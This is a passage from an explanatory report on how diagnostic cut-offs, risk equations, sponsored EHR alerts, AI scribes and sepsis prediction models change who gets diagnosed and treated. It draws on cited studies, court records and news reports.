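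How much a woman gains from treatment depends mostly on her initial risk. According to the Seattle Times, a healthy 50-year-old white woman with osteopenia has a less than 1% chance of breaking a hip within five years. Even if a drug halved that risk, doctors would have to treat at least 200 such women for five years to prevent one hip fracture.

The USPSTF recommends DXA for women 65 and older, and for younger postmenopausal women only if they have a risk factor and a risk calculator also suggests increased risk. It finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening men. The best-studied calculator, FRAX, estimates the ten-year chance of a fracture from age, sex, weight, smoking, earlier fractures and other factors, with or without a scan. It can show that an older woman with a T-score of −2.2 has a higher fracture risk than a younger woman with a T-score of −2.6.

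Doctors also miss people who plainly have the disease, so a health system can treat too many people just below a threshold and too few who have already broken a bone. The Seattle Times cites a Canadian study of 459 emergency patients over 60, in which chest X-rays showed that one in six had spinal fractures suggesting osteoporosis. Radiologists overlooked or failed to report nearly half of these fractures.

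### The PHQ-9 and the count of depressed people

Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, also supported the development of the PHQ-9 with an educational grant and later let anyone use the questionnaire without charge. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, developed it with Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and others from an earlier instrument that required a clinician to ask the questions. A free form that patients complete themselves can spread much faster than an expensive scanner. Pfizer had a motive to promote a test that identified more people as depressed, but its funding does not show that the designers set the cut-off too low.

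The designers' main study, *The PHQ-9* (2001), covered 6,000 patients at 15 clinics. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 of them and found major depression in 41. A cut-off of 10 identified 88% of the patients with major depression and correctly ruled it out in 88% of the others. The designers said that they chose the severity bands partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember, and that other cut-points would have worked about as well.

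Even a cut-off that performs this well inflates survey estimates of depression, as Köse and colleagues found in the US health survey. In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (2020), Brooke Levis and colleagues pooled individual data from 9,242 people in 44 studies who had completed both the questionnaire and a semi-structured diagnostic interview. Prevalence was 24.6% by the questionnaire and 12.1% by the interview.

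Ordinary false positives account for nearly all of the gap. In an earlier analysis by the same group, a cut-off of 10 caught 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest. Among 1,000 people, 121 of them depressed, it would flag about 106 correctly and 132 wrongly, or 24% in all. A cut-off of 14 came closer to the interviews on average, but in a single study it could still be off by around 14 percentage points in either direction. Changing the cut-off would therefore not make the questionnaire a reliable way to count cases.

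Questionnaires can inflate survey estimates of depression without leading doctors to diagnose more of it in the clinic. Simon Gilbody, Trevor Sheldon and Allan House looked for an effect on diagnosis in *Screening and case-finding instruments for depression* (2008), which pooled 16 randomised trials with 7,576 patients. Clinicians who received questionnaire results recognised depression about 27% more often, but most of the effect came from trials that gave them only the high scores. Antidepressant prescriptions did not clearly increase, and patients' symptoms did not improve.

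Most of the trials predate electronic records that turn a score into a suggested diagnosis and an order set, as happened with Anna's. The US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended screening all adults for depression since 2016 and repeated the advice in 2023, while the UK National Screening Committee advises against it.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

The equation used to estimate a test result can change while the diagnostic threshold stays the same. Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the filtration rate stays below 60 millilitres a minute (adjusted for body size) for at least three months, or if there are other signs of damage. Measuring filtration directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories use an equation to estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

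From 2009, US laboratories widely used an equation that estimated kidney filtration from creatinine and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind the equation, Black participants had higher measured filtration on average than other participants with the same creatinine. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that the multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and could delay their care. In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race, and many laboratories soon adopted it.

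For a Black man and a white man, both aged 60 with a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the old equation gives estimates of 63 and 54 respectively. The new one gives both men 58. The Black man is now below 60 and, if the result persists, has chronic kidney disease. A white man of the same age with a creatinine of 1.33 may lose the diagnosis, because his estimate rises from 58 to 61.

James Diao and colleagues applied both equations to US survey data in *National Projections for Clinical Implications of Race-Free Creatinine-Based GFR Estimating Equations* (2023). They estimated that the change would give a new diagnosis to 434,000 Black adults and remove one from 5.5 million other adults, although the public argument was about under-diagnosis in Black patients.

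Unlike the T-score cut-off, the equation can be checked against direct measurements of filtration. Lesley Inker and colleagues did this in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). The old equation typically overestimated filtration by 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. The reform therefore made the errors about the same size for both groups, but slightly worse on average for most people. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race, and the 2024 guideline from the international kidney group KDIGO recommends it where laboratories can provide it.

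The new equation identified some Black patients whose need for a transplant the old one had hidden. US patients can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, and the old multiplier kept some Black patients above that line for longer. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to correct these patients' waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,000 Black candidates had received extra time, two years on average.

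The dispute over race also extends to fracture risk. The US has four versions of the FRAX calculator, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The USPSTF warns that they give Asian, Black and Hispanic women a lower estimated risk than white women with the same age, bone density and other risk factors, so doctors who apply one fixed treatment threshold may offer them treatment less often. Fracture rates are lower in these groups on average, so removing race from the calculator would involve the same kind of trade-off as it did for kidneys, with more treatment for some people and estimates that are less accurate on average for others.

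### PREVENT and eligibility for statins

The American Heart Association released its PREVENT equations in 2023 to replace those US doctors had used since 2013. Both sets estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. The 2013 equations used data from people recruited decades earlier, when heart disease was more common, and often overestimated risk in current patients. Sadiya Khan and colleagues built and tested PREVENT with data from more than six million adults. They left out race, added kidney function and included a separate estimate that covers heart failure as well.

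Timothy Anderson and colleagues compared the two sets of equations in a 2024 *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper on US adults aged 40 to 75 without heart disease. The average estimated risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. At the existing thresholds, the number of people who qualified for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, would have fallen from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 4.1 million of those who would no longer have qualified were already taking one.

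Diao and colleagues showed in *JAMA* the same year that a more accurate equation could lead to more deaths by reducing treatment. Using a wider age range, they projected that 14.3 million fewer people would receive or qualify for statins and 2.6 million fewer for blood pressure drugs. This could cause 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or roughly one for every 130 to 160 people who lost eligibility, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Patients would differ on whether a daily pill is worthwhile at those odds.

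The projections assumed that the thresholds would stay the same, but the guideline committees changed them. The 2025 US blood pressure guideline adopted PREVENT and recommends drugs for people with readings of at least 130/80 if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, now including heart failure, is 7.5% or more. The previous guideline used a 10% threshold with the older equations. Under the new guideline, people at lower risk should first try changes such as diet and exercise for three to six months.

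The 2026 US cholesterol guideline also uses PREVENT, but lowers its thresholds to compensate for the equations' lower estimates. Intermediate risk now runs from 5% to just under 10%, where it used to start at 7.5%, and doctors can consider statins from 3%. Many people whom the new equations would have excluded under the old thresholds therefore remain eligible. The new equations estimate risk better than the old ones, but how many people are treated still depends on the level of risk at which a committee thinks treatment is worthwhile.

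### Separating the label from the treatment

Under the blood pressure guideline, someone with a reading of 132/82 is diagnosed with hypertension whether or not a drug is recommended. *Widening Disease Definitions* (Doust, Treadwell and Bell, 2021) reports that lowering the threshold to 130/80 in 2017 raised the share of US adults with hypertension from 37% to 49%. Advocates of the change expected better diets, more exercise and earlier treatment. Doust and colleagues also list possible harms, including fainting and kidney failure caused by the drugs.

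Kanis had made a similar distinction for bone in 1997, writing that the threshold for diagnosis need not be the threshold for treatment. Watts applied this by telling patients in the middle range that they had "low bone density", which sounds less like an illness, and then using their age, fractures and other risks to decide about drugs. This would avoid some of the harm that Benghauser described, but it would be harder to do when the result is already marked yellow on the printout.

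Wider definitions can also make medicine look more successful than it is. In an invented example, 20 of 100 women diagnosed with osteoporosis break a bone within ten years. A committee then widens the definition to include another 100 women with milder bone loss, 4 of whom break a bone in the same period. The fracture rate among diagnosed women falls from 20% to 12%, even though the same women break bones. Doust and colleagues warn that supporters of early diagnosis can mistake this kind of improvement for proof that early diagnosis works.

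The best test of a new threshold is what happens to the people it adds or removes. Trials show that the scan finds women with T-scores below −2.5 whom treatment helps. In the 1990s, doctors began treating more women with osteopenia, and researchers found some justification only later. The PHQ-9 cut-off doubles the number of apparent cases in surveys, but trials have not shown that it greatly increases treatment. The kidney and heart equations show that a new tool can also take diagnoses and treatment away from millions of people, which critics who expect tools only to expand disease tend to overlook.

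## When payment decides what a tool looks for

Merck paid to spread bone scanners, but a committee had already chosen the cut-offs that the machines applied. A company has more control if it helps write a tool's prompts, and a stronger motive if it earns more each time the tool finds a disease. A pain alert in American health records and a test for narrowed leg arteries are examples. AI scribes may also change what doctors record, but the evidence is harder to interpret.

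### The Practice Fusion pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco software company, gave doctors its electronic health record for free. About 30,000 practices used it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The company earned money partly by selling drug makers alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. In March 2016 it signed a contract with Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, for an alert about pain. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records.

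In a court document, the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion later admitted how the alert worked. The software first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second prompt suggested a longer questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, a third prompt told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

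The menu listed opioids alongside physical therapy, milder painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist, but did not indicate which suited the patient. The opioid entry mentioned extended-release drugs, which release a dose over many hours and carry a higher risk of overdose. Suppose a man sprains his ankle in May, has a toothache in July and rates each pain at 5. His two scores would bring up the menu even though he does not have chronic pain.

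A prompt about pain had some justification, because a federal quality measure covered whether doctors assessed pain and planned follow-up. But in March 2016, four months before the alert went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids if they used opioids at all. It said extended-release opioids were for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read this guidance but left it out of the alert. In 2013 the companies had also discussed using the software to check patients for a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea.

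Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert. In January 2016 its director of eMarketing proposed a box that doctors could tick to show that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would lead them to reconsider the treatment later. Practice Fusion then added extended-release opioids to the treatment options at the marketers' request. The Justice Department's *Information*, the formal charge against Purdue, states that the same director also helped define chronic pain for the alert, so someone whose job was to sell a treatment was helping to decide which patients had the condition it treats.

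Practice Fusion estimated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in sales. In an early forecast, Purdue itself expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids, but expected a return of only about two dollars for each dollar spent.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a little over $26 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture, and in that part of the settlement the company admitted taking illegal payments for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations that the company took kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alerts and made false statements to get its software certified. Practice Fusion did not admit these further claims,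 and no court ruled on them.

Practice Fusion's agreement called the drug company "Pharma Co. X", but that November Purdue pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring with Practice Fusion. Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of extended-release opioids, according to the Justice Department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. In April 2026, a federal court sentenced Purdue to more than $5 billion in criminal penalties for all of its offences, according to the department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the conduct predated the purchase, but the alert stayed in the software until spring 2019.

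### Did the alert change prescribing?

The alert appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the later prompts appeared only for patients with pain, so doctors who treated more of these patients would have seen more prompts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway.

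In its criminal charge against Practice Fusion, the Justice Department (2020) alleged that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Prosecutors based that figure on the same comparison between clinicians who did and did not receive the alerts, and the company's admissions do not include it. NPR's *Health care software firm fined $145M in opioid scheme with drug companies* (2020) reports that some of the prescriptions went to patients who did not need them.

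Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that its users had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. This is more suggestive of an effect, because doctors in general were becoming warier of opioids at the time, but Practice Fusion had good reason to tell a paying client that the alert was working. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have had the worst pain to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the drugs work.

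The two companies publicly presented a research poster showing that the share of treatment plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% to 20.2%. This seems to contradict the claim that the alert increased opioid use, but doctors who received the alert also wrote thousands more plans each month. If the total rose by more than about 64%, the number of plans that included opioids rose too. The poster covered only what doctors wrote in plans, not prescriptions.

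The original analysis plan would have been a better test because it would have measured switches to extended-release drugs and the increase in Purdue's own prescriptions. According to the charge against Purdue, the company removed these measures in June 2016 but left the alert unchanged, after one of its doctors warned that Purdue must not appear to be causing a change in prescribing.

Even if the prosecutors' estimate is right, the alert produced fewer than one extra prescription for every 2,300 times it appeared. Doctors could have ignored it nearly every time, as they do with many drug-safety alerts, and Purdue could still have made money. When an alert appears millions of times, it is therefore little protection that doctors rarely follow it.

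### QuantaFlo and leg arteries

Peripheral artery disease is a narrowing of the arteries that carry blood to the legs, and severe cases can end in amputation. Doctors usually test for it with the ankle-brachial index, which is the systolic blood pressure at the ankle divided by the systolic pressure in the arm. An ankle pressure of 108 and an arm pressure of 135 give an index of 0.80. A narrowed artery lowers the pressure downstream, so doctors generally take an index of 0.90 or less as a sign of the disease.

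QuantaFlo, a device from Semler Scientific, shines light into a finger and a toe to detect changes in blood volume, rather than measuring pressure. Software uses these signals to estimate whether the leg is getting less blood than it should. When the Food and Drug Administration cleared the device for sale, it told Semler not to call it a "digital ABI", according to the Justice Department's *Semler Scientific Inc. and Bard Peripheral Vascular Inc. to Pay Nearly $37M*.

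The evidence that the device is accurate is weak. *How one Medicare Advantage insurer made billions from overdiagnosis*, by the Lown Institute, a US health policy group, notes that the manufacturer sponsored the supporting studies and that they were very small. One found that about one person in ten would get a false positive, but it tested only 15 patients.

In September 2025 Semler agreed to pay $29.75 million and its former distributor, Bard Peripheral Vascular, agreed to pay $7.2 million. The government alleged that they had told doctors Medicare would pay for the test, although Medicare's rules required an ankle-brachial index and excluded tests that use light sensors. Bard admitted some of the allegations, but the settlements did not determine liability. They concerned billing for the test and did not address whether the patients who tested positive had the disease.

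### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

More money depends on what happens after a positive result. Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, and pays more for members with more serious diagnoses. Without this risk adjustment, an insurer would profit by attracting healthy members and avoiding sick ones. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Whistleblower Case Ends In $22.5 Million Independence Blue Cross Settlement* points out that risk adjustment also creates an incentive to report illnesses more serious than those the patients have.

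The Lown Institute puts the additional payment for a diagnosis of peripheral artery disease at about $3,600 per patient. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 members without symptoms, 900 of whom have healthy arteries. If one in ten of those 900 tests positive and is diagnosed, the insurer gets $324,000 for 90 people who don't have the disease. An insurer would normally want to avoid false positives, because it pays for any further tests and treatment. Vikas Saini, the institute's president, argues that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, could profit from them because the diagnoses raised its income without adding much to its costs.

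Correct diagnoses can also lead to overpayment. Suppose that doctors usually record the disease only in patients with painful legs, who cost $3,600 more than average to treat. An insurer that tests everyone will also find people with mild narrowing who need little or no care. If Medicare pays the extra $3,600 for them too, it will overpay even though every diagnosis meets the definition. Some of these people will also be overdiagnosed.

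The institute analysed Medicare claims from 2018 to 2021 for an investigation by the news site STAT. Testing with QuantaFlo and similar products rose greatly among Medicare Advantage patients, while diagnoses of the disease fell in traditional Medicare, where insurers do not receive these payments. UnitedHealth alone recorded more than 1.3 million diagnoses of unspecified artery disease, worth an estimated $4 billion.

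This is fairly good evidence that payment and an easy test together increased diagnoses. It does not show how many were wrong, because members of private plans may differ from other patients and doctors often miss the disease, particularly in Black patients and people on low incomes. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening people without symptoms, so it isn't clear that finding more cases this way helps them.

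The inspector general of the US health department tried to check such diagnoses in 2024 by looking for them elsewhere in patients' records. ClearHealthCosts (2024) reports that insurers had received billions of dollars for diagnoses from health assessments that appeared nowhere else in the patient's records that year. UnitedHealth received $3.7 billion, almost half the total. Either the tool or the clinician had recorded illnesses that patients did not have, or patients with serious illnesses were not getting care for them.

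### The case against UnitedHealth

Robert Kane and Franklin West, two specialists in testing blood vessels, brought the lawsuit that led to the Semler and Bard settlements. They also accuse UnitedHealth of using false QuantaFlo diagnoses to inflate its members' risk scores. The Justice Department declined to join this part of the case, Lawrence (2025) reported when a court unsealed the documents in September 2025. The department's decision does not clear the company. In November 2025 the two men were pursuing the claims without the government's help, according to whistleblower.law's *$37 Million False Claims Act Settlement against Semler Scientific and Bard* (2025).

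That may be difficult. In March 2025 a court-appointed official recommended dismissing a separate case, in which the government claimed it had overpaid UnitedHealth by about $2 billion. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments* quotes her finding that "a mere possibility of an overpayment is not enough". By that standard, a sharp rise in profitable diagnoses would not be enough, and Kane and West would probably need evidence that patients did not have the disease.

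In January 2026 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published a report on UnitedHealth based on 50,000 pages of documents. According to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report says UHG used ‘aggressive strategies’ to increase MA payments* (2026), the report concluded that the company had turned risk adjustment into a major source of profit, which was not the programme's purpose. It described nurses testing members at home for artery disease and AI searching patient records for further diagnoses, but it did not accuse the company of misconduct.

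UnitedHealth rejected the report's description of its practices. The company says in Becker's *Senate finds UnitedHealth used 'aggressive strategies' in Medicare Advantage* that its programmes follow Medicare's requirements, that government audits have confirmed this and that the home visits provide good care. A UnitedHealth lawyer told the committee that the company had stopped using QuantaFlo after changes to Medicare's rules. The timing suggests that the rules influenced whether the company tested people, because they don't affect how useful the result is to a patient.

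### AI scribes and higher billing

An AI scribe can affect payment without recommending any treatment. American doctors bill each office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. A fuller note can justify a higher level. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* compares billing in 2018 and 2024 at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. The share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six.

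| Health system | Established patients, 2018 to 2024 | New patients, 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% to 67.2% | 51.3% to 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% to 52.7% | 42.9% to 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% to 72.9% | 60.5% to 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% to 60.2% | 44.5% to 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% to 64.6% | 47.5% to 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% to 57.7% | 43.7% to 60.2% |

These large increases are poor evidence about the effect of scribes. Most health systems adopted the software only towards the end of the period, and new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose the billing level. Trilliant also had no comparison group of health systems without scribes. Its earlier research had found a general rise, with the second-highest level for established patients in US doctors' offices going from 38.5% of visits in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

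Trilliant thinks the scribes probably revealed work that doctors had always done but not written down. It considers fraud unlikely because doctors or software companies across unrelated health systems would have had to conspire. But software that tends to choose the more serious wording would inflate billing wherever hospitals installed it, even if nobody intended that. Trilliant itself notes that developers can program AI to list billing codes in whatever order pays best.

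Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied 1,565 UCSF physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, comparing the 698 who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units, the units Medicare uses to price medical work, which was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 2.8% more patients. If both percentages apply to the same typical physician, billing per visit rose by about 3%, so only about half the gain came from seeing more people.

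Insurers rejected the same proportion of claims from both groups, which is reassuring about the paperwork. But an insurer usually checks whether the note supports the bill, and if the scribe overstates what happened, the two can match and both be wrong. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have been trying to increase their output anyway.

Higher visit levels do not necessarily mean more diagnoses. A 2026 study from the University of California, Irvine, is more relevant to how scribes record illness. According to HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), the researchers compared 62,811 AI-drafted note sections from two companies' scribes with the versions doctors signed, tracking 536 words and phrases that express uncertainty. Doctors added such wording more often than they removed it, and their most common substitution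 was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

Small changes like these can determine whether a patient has a diagnosis on record. Under US coding rules, a doctor's office may not code a condition described in the note as possible or probable, and must code the symptom instead. If Anna's doctor signs a draft with the diagnosis "depression", the office can bill for depression, but if the doctor changes it to "possible depression", the office has to bill for her tiredness.

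The edits show that doctors sometimes correct a draft that sounds too certain. But most sections had no such change, either because the draft was right or because the doctor did not check it closely. The researchers did not count how many overconfident drafts doctors signed uncorrected, or how many of those led to a wrong code.

### Fuller records or inflated ones

Some of the increase probably reflects real illness and real work. Busy doctors leave things out of their notes, including kidney disease that an algorithm can find in the laboratory results. The doctors' edits suggest that scribes can also overstate a diagnosis. Both effects could occur in the same clinic, and four kinds of data could separate them, though a total of billing codes cannot.

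| Data | Result that suggests fuller recording | Result that suggests inflated recording |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of visits, which reviewers compare with the notes and codes | The conversation and examination support the code | The code describes more illness or work than the visit involved |
| Standard tests on a random sample of newly diagnosed patients | Most have the disease | Many do not have it |
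| Care over the following year | Doctors monitor or treat the condition | The diagnosis appears once and nobody acts on it |
| Later illness and deaths | Newly diagnosed patients fare like others with the disease | They fare like similar people without it |

Standard tests would be most useful for a diagnosis like peripheral artery disease, which doctors could recheck with an ankle-brachial index. The tests would not detect overdiagnosis, however. Whether patients later become ill is better evidence of that, although good treatment can make sick people fare better. A health system could also assign scribe software to doctors at random to measure how much of the increase in codes the software caused, then use the other data to judge whether the additional codes were accurate.

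Trilliant argues that auditors could settle the matter fairly easily because AI scribes create a digital record of each visit. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, warns in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (July 2026) that some scribes may not store the recording or transcript. It adds that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. Keeping recordings would make audits easier but would also put patients' privacy at greater risk. Without them, an auditor may have only the signed note to check a code against, and the scribe wrote the first draft of that note. Prediction models may later learn from any wrong codes that result.

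## What a prediction model learns to call sepsis

A wrong diagnosis code can do harm long after an insurer has paid the claim, because developers train prediction models on old patient records. They give the model the facts recorded about each patient and a training label, which is the outcome it must learn to predict. The model adjusts its calculations until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are its only information about which patients had the disease. If doctors often missed a condition, the model learns to give low scores to patients like those they missed, and a test on similar records will count those scores as correct.

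This hardly matters for a broken hip, because an X-ray settles nearly every case. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is much harder to label. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early treatment can save lives, but no single test shows who has sepsis, and signs such as fever and confusion have many other causes. Researchers therefore use rules to label past patients, and they use several that label some patients differently.

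### Different definitions, different patients

The first international definition, from the 1990s, relied on temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis* notes that many intensive care patients meet these criteria whatever their illness, while some people with severe infections and failing organs do not meet them. The third definition, Sepsis-3 (2016), describes sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection.

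No entry in a patient's record shows a dysregulated response, so researchers substitute a rule that a computer can apply. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rule with two parts. The first part, suspected infection, requires an order for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and at least two doses of antibiotics, with the first dose given between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The second part, organ dysfunction, requires the patient's score on a scale called SOFA to worsen by at least two points around the same time.

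The infection part of the rule depends on what doctors did, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated goes into the data as a patient without sepsis. The organ part, which uses the SOFA scale, has a different weakness. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, the task force behind Sepsis-3 drew on the records of 148,907 patients with suspected infection. It chose SOFA because the scale was simple and predicted deaths in intensive care better than the 1990s criteria did, but a sign that a patient may die is not necessarily a sign of sepsis.

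US government agencies use two other definitions. Medicare's quality measure for hospitals, SEP-1, combines at least two of the 1990s criteria with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed to track national trends, requires a culture, several days of antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Some developers and researchers count patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it.

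In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. They also tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the health records of about half of US patients.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC of Epic's model |
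|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 definitions disagree about at least 3,466 visits. The model's AUROC differs by 0.09 between the two definitions on the same patients.

The definitions can also give one patient different onset times. Suppose a man arrives at 8:00 with a fever and a fast pulse. At 9:00 a doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and at 14:00 a test shows that his kidneys are failing. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotics, so his sepsis begins at 9:00. They date SEP-1 from the abnormal vital signs and organ dysfunction together, so it begins at 14:00. An alert at 11:00 would be two hours late by the first definition and three hours early by the second.

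### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic trained the first version of its model on about 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic labelled cases as sepsis if they were billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

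Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave at least 0.76. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) and caught the other 843. It still produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), so only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

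Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from how sepsis was labeled. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He considered billing codes alone too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The Michigan definition accepted billing codes only when the patient also had abnormal vital signs or blood counts and evidence of organ dysfunction. It also accepted cases that met the CDC's criteria.

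Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases as it did at the lower one.

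The 183 patients the model flagged deserve more attention because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the roughly 870 patients who were treated late. Only one in 38 hospitalisations with alerts involved one of those 183 patients, which makes alert fatigue a serious concern.

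Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

### How a doctor's suspicion leaks into the score

The lowest of those figures comes from Kamran and colleagues, who tested whether the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. They were looking for label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs already contain clues to the outcome it is supposed to predict.

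In the case of the man who arrived at 8:00, the doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders cultures and antibiotics. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so his score rises once the orders are in the electronic record. At 14:00, a kidney test result means he now meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the 10:00 score with the 14:00 onset will count this as a correct prediction four hours ahead, although the doctor had already begun treatment.

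Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, removing more of its later predictions each time.

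| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. If so, the model often alerted doctors to something they had already noticed.

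Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. To allow for this, the study included a simple comparison model built from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the decline in Epic's model could reflect the harder task. The comparison isn't perfect, since a worried nurse may check a patient more often and record worse scores. But neither model could identify sepsis before clinicians began to act on it.

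Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits. One had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and another had found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in antibiotic use.

The evidence that the alert reduced deaths is weak. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and identified sepsis by billing codes. If staff began to code milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if the alert saved nobody, just as the fracture rate among people diagnosed with osteoporosis falls when the definition is widened.

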